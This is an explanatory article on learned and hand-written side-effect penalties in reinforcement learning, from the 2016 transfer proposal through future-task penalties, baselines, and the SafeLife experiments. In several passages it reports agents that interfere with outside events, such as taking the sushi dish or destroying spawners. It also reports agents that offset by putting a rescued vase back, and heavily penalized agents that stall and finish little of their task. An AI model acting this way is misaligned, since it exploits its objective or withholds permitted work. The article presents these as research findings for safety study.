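# Learned side-effect penalties meant to carry over from one task to another

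## The 2016 suggestion to learn a side-effect penalty and reuse it

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Designers can discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward, and they can either write the penalty by hand or train a model to supply it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested in a single paragraph that a penalty learned on some tasks might be reused on others. A painting robot, for example, would not have to relearn what a cleaning robot had already learned about breaking things. Few researchers have followed up on this suggestion.

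Scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley jointly published the paper on June 22, 2016. It describes five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning, starting with side effects. In the accompanying announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

The standard example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is shorter. The designer can add a negative reward for hitting the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. The robot receives no penalty for accidents left off the list, so even a tiny gain on the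 task is enough to make it cause a large disruption.

Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on several side-effect penalties, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. In her slides, she contrasts breaking a vase, which is unnecessary for delivering a box, with breaking eggs, which is necessary for making an omelette (Krakovna (2019), in *Measuring side effects*). What counts as a side effect therefore depends on the task, which matters for any plan to reuse a penalty on a different task.

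### Reward, policy, value and penalty strength

The box-moving robot is an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as "robot by the west wall, box in gripper, vase intact". It picks an action using a rule called its *policy*, which covers every state. The environment then moves to a new state, and the *reward function* scores the step with a number.

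A reward scores one moment. A *value function* estimates everything still to come. For a policy π and a starting state s₀, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected sum of rewards:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and the expectation averages over chance events and any randomness in the policy. A common variant, the action-value function Q(s, a), gives the expected total after taking action a in state s.

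A *task* is a reward function in a given environment. The environment includes the possible states and actions, and the *dynamics*, which determine how actions change the state. Two tasks can have the same room, robot and physics but different reward functions.

With a side-effect penalty P, the agent maximises the total of

$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) - \beta \cdot P(s)$$

The number β (some authors write λ) is the *penalty strength*. P ranks outcomes by how much they disturb the surroundings, and β sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a disturbance. At β = 0 the agent ignores side effects. At a very high β, doing nothing may be its best option.

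### Writing the penalty by hand

Amodei and colleagues called the penalty an "impact regularizer", and defining one was the first of their five approaches to side effects. The obvious definition is the distance between the present state and the initial state. They rejected it because a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including natural changes and those made by other people. If someone set a cup on the table, the robot would get a better score by removing it. Lowering the penalty by stopping events that the agent did not cause is called interference.

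A better definition compares the state that the agent brings about with the state that would have followed had it stayed passive, which leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. The course of events used for comparison is the *baseline*, and it is hard to choose. For example, a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. Amodei and colleagues therefore also considered a baseline policy that designers know to be safe, though not very good at the task. They also warned that the result may depend on how the designer describes states and measures distance, since a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing depending on the description.

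In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) later sorted the choices into a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and the strength of the penalty. None of these has a setting that works everywhere. Inaction is a sensible baseline for a cleaning robot but a disastrous one for a car on a highway. Where the surroundings react strongly to ordinary actions, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one may allow harmful effects.

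### Learning the penalty over many tasks

"Learn an Impact Regularizer" was the second approach on the list. The designer would train a general penalty over many tasks and then apply it to new ones, instead of formalising "change to the environment". This is a form of transfer learning, in which something learned on one task is reused on another. The other three approaches were to limit the agent's potential influence, to have it take account of other agents' interests, and to make it uncertain about its own reward.

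Amodei and colleagues suggested transferring what an agent learns about side effects separately, rather than transferring everything it has learned, because "side effects may be more similar across tasks than the main goal is". A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should probably avoid knocking over furniture. Even a factory control robot, whose job resembles neither, should probably avoid knocking over very similar objects. Amodei and colleagues proposed training the side-effect component and the task component with separate parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a learned model, so that the designer could keep one set and discard the other. They expected this to speed up learning on the new task, perhaps substantially.

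There is a fair argument behind the conjecture. People have already arranged their rooms to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better, whatever errand the robot is on. Lindner and colleagues express the same thought by splitting the true reward in two:

$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) + R_{\text{env}}(s)$$

The environment part, R_env, covers how the agent should behave regardless of its task. If the split were exact, R_env would by definition carry over to any new task in the same environment, and the only difficulty would be learning it. But the split cannot be quite exact, as the omelette example shows. A penalty on broken eggs, learned for a robot that stocks refrigerators, will obstruct a robot that cooks. How much of R_env carries over is an empirical question, and not all of the later evidence is encouraging. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail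 to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) found that safe behaviour generalised to new tasks less well than task skill did.

Amodei and colleagues cited model-based reinforcement learning as a precedent. In this approach, an agent learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. A door opens the same way whether a robot is fetching tea or delivering mail, so the model stays useful when the errand changes. The value function does not, because it sums rewards from the old errand. The survey they cited for the comparison, Taylor and Stone's *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2009), describes a 1997 experiment in which Atkeson and Santamaria applied a dynamics model learned on one task directly to another that differed only in reward. The agent did better at the start of the new task, at the end of training, and in total reward. The 2016 proposal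 would likewise carry a learned side-effect penalty from one task to another.

The analogy is weaker than it looks in one respect. An agent can correct a dynamics model from its own observations, by predicting the next state, taking a step, and checking whether the prediction was right. It can't correct a side-effect penalty this way, because a robot that breaks a vase can observe the pieces on the floor but not whether anyone minded.

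The comparison also fits the factory robot much less well. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, distinguishes moving a dynamics model to a task with a new reward, such as a new level of a video game, from moving it to slightly different dynamics, as when a robot leaves simulation for the real world. A painting robot and a cleaning robot in one house might fit the first, easier case. A factory robot would probably have different sensors and movements too. Taylor and Stone note that when two tasks describe states or actions differently, transfer methods typically need a mapping between them, and that much of the work they surveyed assumed a human had provided a correct one. A machine without a "vase upright" input could not use a penalty that requires it. Amodei and colleagues did not discuss this problem.

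"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests a further advantage. If designers know, or have certified, that a penalty produces safe behaviour on one task, they might find it easier to establish that the penalty is safe on others. They would still need to establish this, because safety on one task does not guarantee safety on another.

### Two tasks in one room

For example, a robot works in a square room marked out as a grid, with a vase on the middle square. In the first task, the robot carries a box from the west side to the east. It earns 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for every step. The straight route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and the route around the vase takes 6. In the second task, the robot carries a lamp from the south side to the north, and the two routes are the same lengths as before. A different designer wrote the second reward and happened to use larger units,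 so the robot earns 20 for delivery and loses 2 for every step. The penalty is 1 for a broken vase and 0 otherwise.

| Task and route | Task reward | Penalty | Total at β = 3 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, through the vase | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Box, around the vase | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lamp, through the vase | 12 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Lamp, around the vase | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the robot has learned the box task and now has to learn the lamp task. With separate parameters, the designer can keep the part that penalizes breaking the vase and discard the reward for delivering a box to the east side, along with the policy and value function built on that reward. A single set of parameters would be awkward to reuse because the values in it depend on the task. In the box task, the square just west of the vase has a value of 5, which is 10 for delivery minus the 5 steps left on the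 way around the vase. Without the vase, the value would be 7. In the lamp task, the same square has a value of 14, because the robot can reach the north side from there in 3 steps without meeting the vase. The value of 5 combines the delivery reward, the step penalty and the effect of the vase, and nobody can recover the vase's share from that number alone.

The example also shows why it helps to train on many tasks. From the box task alone, a model could equally well learn to penalise entering the middle square. That rule fits the training data perfectly and also works for the lamp, but it fails once someone moves the vase. Tasks with the vase in different places would distinguish this rule from a penalty for breaking the vase, and tasks with different goals would help to distinguish that penalty from the reward for the box.

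Certifying a penalty on one task doesn't guarantee that it will prevent damage on another. At β = 3, the robot with the box always goes around the vase, because going around earns 4 and going through earns 3. An inspector could watch a thousand deliveries without seeing a breakage. The designer then moves the same penalty, at the same strength, to the lamp task. Going through the vase now earns 9 and going around earns 8, so the robot breaks it. The penalty is unchanged, but the new task counts reward in larger units. At β = 5, the robot avoids the vase in both tasks. The inspector certified a combination of penalty, strength and task reward, and the move to the lamp task changed the task reward.

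### The proposed experiments and what they left open

Amodei and colleagues ended their discussion of side effects by proposing some simple experiments for any of the five approaches. They would start with a toy environment where the agent has one easy job, such as pushing a block, and many different breakable things stand in its way. The agent should learn to avoid these obstacles without being explicitly told to. Each episode would have the same goal but a different random obstacle course, to keep the agent from just memorising one layout. They thought existing test environments with lava flows, rooms and keys might be suitable. If that worked, the next step might be real environments, where they expected more complexity and more varied side effects. Ultimately they wanted the penalty to show "successful transfer to totally new applications".

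This sequence has a large gap. The obstacle courses vary the surroundings but keep the goal fixed, whereas the conjecture is about what happens when the goal changes. No step before the last has to test a change of goal, and by then everything else may have changed too, so a failure would be hard to interpret. A test with the box and the lamp would fit in between, because it would keep the same room and change the errand.

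The paper describes its ideas on side effects as preliminary and not fully fleshed out, which is accurate for the learned penalty. It gives no algorithm and does not settle whether the separate parameters should form a term in the reward, a second value function or a part of the policy, though "regularizer" suggests the first. Side effects had no counterpart to the worked-out separation in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the same month. That paper separates dynamics from rewards in how it represents the value function, proves two theorems about the method, and tests it on navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm.

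The proposal also included no source of labels, meaning information about which changes are harmful. If nobody tells the agent about vases on the new task, it has to learn about them on the old tasks, where someone or something must have supplied the information. Lindner and colleagues list some later methods for learning what an agent should leave alone. One is to ask a human overseer which features of the environment the agent may change. Another is to infer what people care about from how they have left a room.

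The suggestion also doesn't include a way to measure success. Taylor and Stone give five common measures of transfer: performance at the start of the new task, performance at the end, total reward, the ratio of total reward with and without transfer, and the time needed to reach a set level of performance. If these were applied to task reward alone, a robot that learned to deliver lamps quickly would score highly even if it broke the vase. Counting only breakages is also inadequate, since a robot that never moves breaks nothing. A test of a transferred penalty needs to measure both task reward and breakages, and compare the results with those of an agent that learned the new task without the transferred penalty.

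The experiments that came later filled these gaps in different ways, and some of them moved something other than a penalty. Four questions make them comparable:

- What did people fix by hand? In the room with the vase, this would include the penalty strength and the list of features that the penalty can take as inputs.
- What did the system learn, and from what information? The example assumes that it learned the price of a broken vase, and leaves open who told it.
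- What did the researchers carry over to the new task? It could be a penalty, a value function, a predictor of harm or a whole policy. It also matters whether the transferred part received further training; transfer without any is called zero-shot.
- How far did the new setting lie from the old one? A lamp instead of a box in the same room is a short distance. A new arrangement of the furniture, a different building and a different kind of robot lie progressively further off.

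## Penalising the loss of possible future tasks

The 2016 suggestion left open where the labels for harmful changes would come from. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a penalty that doesn't need them in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They reasoned that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the robot to use it. If so, the designer only has to describe the tasks that might come next, and the agent can work out which changes would interfere with them.

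The authors, all at DeepMind, treated the agent's current task as the first of two. The second takes place in the same environment, without a reset, and the agent does not know beforehand what it will be. A robot that breaks the vase while crossing the room cannot later earn reward for putting flowers in it. Krakovna told AXRP that a broken vase would not matter in a throwaway environment, where nothing comes afterwards.

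### A reward for keeping options open

In each state s, the agent receives its task reward plus an auxiliary reward:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i V_i^*(s) \, F(i)$$

This formula adds a reward for keeping options open instead of subtracting a penalty for disturbance. The effect is much the same, because an agent that destroys an option loses reward. The parts are as follows:

- F(i) is the probability that future task i comes next. Each task is to reach one particular state of the environment, and every state has the same probability, 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.
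- V*ᵢ(s) is the value of task i to an agent that starts from state s and acts as well as possible. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A goal n steps away is therefore worth γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A goal out of reach is worth 0. If chance plays a part, the value is the average of γⁿ over the possible numbers of steps.
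- D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ on every step before that. This treats γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.
- β is the penalty strength, here the importance of future tasks relative to the current one.

The factor D keeps the agent from gaining by delaying the end of the episode. The discounted weights on the auxiliary reward sum to 1 over an episode, so an agent whose options stay constant gets the same total auxiliary reward whether it finishes early or late.

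Real tasks are more complicated than reaching a single state, but Krakovna and colleagues expected single-state goals to cover most of them. For example, an agent that preserves each of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a box and γ is 0.9. The short route takes four steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes six. There are ten equally likely future goals, each four steps from where the robot finishes, and six of them require the vase. For simplicity, this example counts only the auxiliary reward on the final step, where D is 1.

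Each goal within reach is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. After the detour all ten are within reach, so the average is 0.656. After the short route only four are, and the average falls to 0.262. Discounting the final rewards by the length of each route gives:

$$\text{short route: } 0.9^4(1 + 0.262\beta) = 0.656 + 0.172\beta$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.9^6(1 + 0.656\beta) = 0.531 + 0.349\beta$$

The detour scores higher than the short route once β exceeds about 0.71. At β = 0.5 the short route scores 0.74 and the detour 0.71, while at β = 1 the detour scores 0.88 and the short route 0.83. Counting the auxiliary reward on every step lowers the threshold to about 0.39, if the vase breaks on the second step and the goals stay four steps away throughout.

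If the delivery earned 10 instead of 1, the threshold of 0.71 would become 7.1. The same problem with units arose in the room with the box and the lamp. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task. On AXRP, Krakovna described starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent began doing something useful. She called this ad hoc, since a large enough step down could skip the range in which the agent both does its task and avoids side effects.

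In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), one reviewer worried that an agent would never cook eggs for breakfast because it might need them for a cake. In the formula, the cake is one of many possible goals, and a large enough reward for breakfast outweighs it. But the designer has to find a β at which the agent will use the eggs for breakfast but won't break the vase to shorten its walk, and such a value is not guaranteed to exist.

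### Reversibility, interference and the baseline

Under an older auxiliary reward, called *reversibility*, the agent earns reward for remaining able to return to its starting state. It uses the same formula as the future-task reward, but with only one future task, which is to reach the starting state. This works when the agent can do its current task without any irreversible step. If the task requires one, the agent loses the whole reward and has no reason to avoid further damage, so breaking an egg is penalised as much as setting the kitchen on fire. Averaging over many goals fixes this, because breaking an egg makes only a few of them unreachable, while a fire rules out most.

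The averaging still gives the agent a reason to interfere, because it loses reward whenever options disappear, whoever removed them. The standard test is a small grid world of a sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, every future task that involves it becomes impossible. An agent with the formula above therefore has an incentive to take the dish off the belt on the way to its own, unrelated goal.

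Krakovna and colleagues defined interference formally. The designer supplies a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, to represent what happens by default. The designer then sets the task reward to zero, so the agent has only the auxiliary reward to pursue. If some policy now earns more than the baseline policy, the auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere.

The basic formula nearly always fails this test. For example, a world might have two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves permanently from the first state to the second, but the agent can act to keep it in the first, from which both states remain reachable. With γ at 0.9, the formula favours keeping the world in the first state unless the second is at least ten times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

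The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. Both then set out for the same future goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The agent collects its reward only when both are there. If the agent is n steps from the goal and the reference agent, in state s′, is n′ steps away, the goal is worth

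$$V_i^*(s, s') = \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

In the restaurant, the reference agent has let the customer eat the sushi, so it can never reach a goal that involves the sushi. Those goals are therefore worth nothing whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. Goals that involve the vase on the floor still count, because the vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing.

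In deterministic environments, where chance plays no part, this provably removes the incentive. At any moment, a goal is worth at most γ to the power n′, because the agent gets no reward for it until the reference agent reaches it. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets that maximum. This holds for every goal at every moment, and therefore for the weighted total, so no policy can do better than the baseline policy when there is no task reward.

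The proof does not hold when events are random. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase, and that the outcome for the agent is independent of the outcome for the imaginary reference agent. If the agent leaves the person alone, the vase survives in both cases 81% of the time. If it blocks the person, its own vase always survives, which raises the figure to 90%, so the agent has an incentive to block. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving both agents the same random events, which is possible in a simulator, but they did not know how to do it anywhere else.

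Taking the smaller of two values has another drawback. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri imagined a second, hostile AI that would ruin the world if the first one stood idle. The reference agent would then end up in a world where hardly any goal is achievable, and the auxiliary reward would drop to zero. Even if the first AI prevented the disaster, the auxiliary reward would give it no reason to avoid side effects from then on. They ran no experiment, but the conclusion follows from the formula. The same problem would arise if the robot put out a house fire.

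### Relative reachability and the open door

The formula with a baseline closely resembles a penalty that some of the same researchers had already built. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how much harder it had become to reach each state than it would have been from the baseline state s′:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

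Here R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s, again γ to the power of the number of steps. The agent receives a penalty for making a state harder to reach but no credit for making one easier to reach. In a deterministic environment, the penalty for each state equals γ^n′ minus the future-task value above. The agent cannot influence n′, so the two methods create the same incentives if they use the same baseline. Krakovna told AXRP that the later paper was meant to give existing methods a firmer basis. These include attainable utility preservation, a closely related method that compares the agent's ability to earn a range of rewards.

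The two papers differ on the baseline. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favoured a *stepwise* baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent done nothing on its latest step only. They had found a problem with the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken under that baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. In their experiments, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline avoids this *offsetting* because, once the vase is off the belt, it stays off the belt in the baseline too.

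By 2020 they had changed their minds and preferred a baseline of doing nothing from the start to a stepwise one. Their example was an agent that has to leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that simulates the future penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, by the same amount whether or not it then closes the door behind it. One step later, the baseline includes the open door and the vase that will break, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. With a baseline of doing nothing from the start, the comparison is still with a closed door and an intact vase, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

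Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode, and relied on the task reward to stop the agent from putting the vase back on the conveyor belt. If the designer rewards the agent for every moment that the vase is off the belt, instead of once for the rescue, the agent no longer benefits from putting it back. This makes the reward harder to write, because the designer has to know which effects belong to the task.

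Krakovna was not satisfied with either baseline. On AXRP she pointed out that an agent in continuous use would be compared with a world in which it had never acted, and that this comparison grows less relevant every day. The choice of default action can also cause problems, as with the car on the highway. Krakovna and colleagues noted that if the default action leads to a crash, a driving agent compared with it receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. A designer who applies the side-effect penalty to a different kind of machine may therefore have to rewrite part of it.

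### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested four options on five small grids: no auxiliary reward, the reversibility reward, and the future-task reward with and without a baseline. One grid was the sushi restaurant, and another had a vase on the shortest path. In the third, a box blocked the way, and the agent could either push it into a corner permanently or take slightly longer to push it somewhere it could be moved back from. The last two were puzzles with two or three boxes and an equal number of coins to collect. The coins disappear when collected, so completing the task is irreversible.

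They also tried two ways of computing the future-task reward. The exact version stored a separate value for every pair of start and goal. The approximate version used a small neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value, which saves memory but introduces errors. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, from 10 random seeds (independent training runs) for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate ones.

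| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
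| Future tasks, baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact version with a baseline made no mistakes wherever it could run. Reversibility failed in the box and coin grids, as the theory predicts. It made no mistakes in the restaurant grid only because the agent can never return to the starting state there, so the reward never varies. The baseline mattered only in the restaurant, because in the other grids nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

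Only the approximate version might scale up, but it was less reliable. It removed about three quarters of the side effects with two boxes and about two thirds with three, leaving roughly one box stuck per episode. The search for β accepted only values at which exact agents earned the full task reward and approximate agents earned at least 90% of it, so the agents were not avoiding side effects by standing still.

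Two objections in the NeurIPS reviews concern scale. The formula assumes that the best policy for every possible goal is already known, and one reviewer asked why anyone who had those policies would need help with side effects. The agents in the experiments learned the values of these policies themselves, but those that did so exactly could not store all the values for even three boxes. Another reviewer gave the example of a robot in a museum, which would need a future task for every statue. A uniform distribution over all states includes every statue, but the experiments estimated the auxiliary reward from a sample of ten goals, which would miss most of the collection in a large museum.

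### What could move to a new task

In these experiments, the researchers set the formula, the uniform distribution over goals, the baseline policy and the description of states by hand. They also chose β separately for each agent in each grid, by searching over eight values from 0.3 to 1,000. The agents learned the values of the goals and the results of doing nothing from their own movements. The researchers tested each agent in the grid where it had trained, and did not transfer any learned component to another environment.

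The formula isn't specific to vases, so a designer could write it into any agent that can estimate how far it is from its goals. That would reuse a hand-written rule, but the agent would still have to learn, in each new room, the numbers that make the rule useful there.

Some reuse should be possible within one room, because the number of steps to a goal depends on the layout and the dynamics, not on the current errand. A robot that learned these values while delivering boxes could keep them when it started delivering lamps. It could also correct them by trying to reach a goal and counting the steps. This is the closest the method comes to the 2016 proposal, but Krakovna and colleagues did not test it.

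The penalty is harder to apply in a new building. Schimpf and Fluri objected that the agent has no working penalty until it finishes a warm-up period in which it learns its values. It may do damage during that period if it learns in the real world, and values learned in a simulator may be wrong outside it.

How well such penalties serve tasks that the agent has never seen is a separate question, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, came nearest to measuring it. They imagined a designer who gives the agent a provisional reward and reveals the true one later, with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then, they proved, the agent does best by maximising

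$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a correspondingly steeper discount. The expectations average over all the rewards that might turn out to be the true one. The first term is the reward the agent can expect now, and the second is how well it could do once it knew. The future-task method is approximately the case in which every goal state is equally likely.

Turner and colleagues trained an agent with the attainable utility preservation penalty and an ordinary agent in two small grids. After ten steps, they switched both agents to rewards held out from training and scored how well each could still do. In a grid with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, the agent with the penalty scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random rewards. In a grid with a pedestrian to avoid, it scored higher on 493, no better than chance, and the researchers did not know why. Both agents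 were tested in the same grids they had trained in.

### Who decides which tasks might come next

A uniform distribution treats every state as an equally likely goal. That is convenient in a grid, but in a house it would give a particular arrangement of crumbs the same weight as an intact vase. The choice of distribution strongly affects how large β must be. In the worked example, six goals in ten need the vase, and with the auxiliary reward counted on every step, the robot spares it once β exceeds about 0.39. If only one goal in ten needed the vase, β would have to exceed about 2.3.

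The description of states raises the same difficulty. If a state included the position of every air molecule, no agent could restore an earlier state. Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. She agreed that an impact measure containing no information about human values would probably not be useful.

The obvious remedy is to learn the distribution of future tasks from people. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that human feedback could set a weight for each state, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning the task distribution in the same way. This would bring the method much closer to the 2016 suggestion, because the learned distribution would record what people want left intact, and a designer could try it on a new task.

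Nobody appears to have done this in the years just after the proposal, though this is less certain for the period since 2023. In 2021, Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that she would still like to see work on such weights. Turner and colleagues remarked in 2022 that the distribution over objectives is itself hard to specify, and used random rewards.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, extended the idea without solving this problem. They noticed that the future-task reward counts only what the agent could do later. A robot that cannot arrange flowers loses no reward by breaking the vase, even if the people in the house can arrange them. Their agent instead received a reward based on what others could achieve. In one experiment, two agents shared a workshop with a single key. When the first agent gave even a little weight to the second agent's reward, it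 returned the key on its way out, which lowered its own reward by 1 point and spared the second agent a loss of 90. But the researchers supplied the information about the other agent themselves, and they listed how to acquire a realistic distribution as a limitation of their work.

### Anticipatory planning

A related method from robotics did carry a learned estimate into new surroundings. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, considered a household robot that receives its tasks one at a time. A robot told to clear the dining table might put a dirty plate on the desk, because the desk is nearest, and then have to move it again when someone needs the desk. Their planner chooses actions that minimise the effort of the current task plus the expected effort of the next one, so it would put the plate in the sink.

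Computing the expected cost of every possible next task takes too long while the robot is working. Dhakal and colleagues therefore computed it in advance for 200 random arrangements in each of 250 simulated worlds, where a robot moves blocks between coloured regions. They trained a neural network to estimate this cost from a description of the objects and their positions, and set aside 150 other worlds for testing. Once the network was trained, the robot no longer needed the list of possible tasks.

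The robot was then tested on 100 sequences of ten tasks in each of 32 randomly generated worlds. Planning for the next task lowered the average cost per task from 827.8 to 785.1, or about 5%. When the robot could also tidy up before its first task, the average fell to 735.9, a reduction of 11%, not counting the cost of the tidying itself.

The network was used in worlds much like those it was trained on. All the worlds came from the same generator, and the researchers had written the 20 to 25 possible tasks for each one by hand, so the layouts were new but the kinds of task were familiar. The network also learned to predict only the robot's own effort on its next task, which is narrower than harm. An object that no task on the list required would have no protection.

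## A safe agent trained on one SafeLife task and reused on others

In October 2020, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright published the closest test of the 2016 suggestion, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then used it, without further training, to restrain agents that were learning other tasks. The reused agent had its own parameters, as Amodei and colleagues had proposed, and had learned only about side effects, unlike the network in the anticipatory planning experiments.

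The experiment used SafeLife, a family of grid games that Carroll Wainwright had built a year earlier with Peter Eckersley at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The games' rules and scoring strongly affect what the experiment can show.

### Building and removing in the Game of Life

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, wanted surroundings that an agent could damage in more ways than a designer could list. They started from Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules for a grid of living and dead cells. Each cell has eight neighbours, and all the cells change together on every step:

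- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies.
- Every other cell stays as it is.

Small acts can have large or delayed effects under these rules. A two-by-two block of living cells lasts indefinitely, because each cell has three living neighbours. If an agent removes one cell and walks away, the block grows back, but if it removes two, the other two die.

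SafeLife adds an agent to this world. On each step, the agent can move in one of four directions, create or destroy a living cell next to it in one of those directions, or do nothing. The eight cells around the agent freeze while it is there, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past.

In the building task, which SafeLife calls *append*, the agent earns three points for every living cell it adds to a blue square. In the removing task, *prune*, it earns one point for every red cell it clears. It loses the points if its work is undone, and gets one extra point for reaching the exit. Most boards also contain green patterns, which are worth no points. These are often next to the red cells or blue squares, and the quickest way to finish the task wrecks them.

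Some boards are still, so nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Others contain *spawners*, which keep producing random yellow cells. A program generates the training boards at random, and each type of task has 100 fixed test boards of 26 by 26 squares.

In SafeLife, a researcher can change the goal without changing the rules of the world, as in the room with the box and the lamp.

### Scoring the damage after the episode

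SafeLife measures side effects against a baseline in which the agent does nothing. Boards with spawners change partly at random, so this baseline has no single outcome, and Wainwright and Eckersley compared averages instead. When the agent finishes after t steps, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps without the agent. It also runs an untouched copy of the starting board for t + 1,000 steps. For each square, it records how often the square held a green cell during the last 1,000 steps of each run.

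The result is two maps of green cells, and the side-effect score is the *earth-mover distance* between them, the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Moving a cell by d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the score, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five, and never more than 1. A cell with no counterpart on the other map adds 1. Pushing a green cell aside therefore counts for much less than destroying it. A score of zero is perfect, and the published tables give each score as a fraction of the most damage possible on that board.

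Wainwright and Eckersley reserved this score for testing because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than avoid side effects in general. They allowed a penalty during training only if it covered cells of every colour.

### What a simple penalty achieved

The comparison agents learned with a deliberately crude penalty. An agent loses λ, the penalty strength, each time a cell changes from its starting state, and gets λ back if the cell returns to that state. Cells that hold the agent or its goals are exempt. The training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. The table gives averages over the 100 test boards, each played ten times. Episodes end after about 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't reached the exit.

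| Task and board | λ | Share of possible task reward | Steps | Damage to green cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, still | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 |
| Building, still | 1 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 |
| Building, still | 2 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 |
| Removing, still | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 |
| Removing, still | 1 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 |
| Removing, still | 2 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 |
| Building, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 |
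| Building, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 |
| Building, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 |
| Removing, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 |
| Removing, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 |
| Removing, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 |

On still boards, the penalty reduced the damage, but the agents worked more slowly and finished less. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes a penalized building agent that wandered the board looking for another safe place to build and never found one.

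The penalty worked badly when spawners were present, because every new yellow cell counted against the agent. Some agents responded by destroying the spawners, a clear case of interference. In the removing task, a penalty strength of 0.5 raised damage to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. At a strength of 1.5, damage to green cells fell to 0.01, but the agent earned only 1% of the possible reward.

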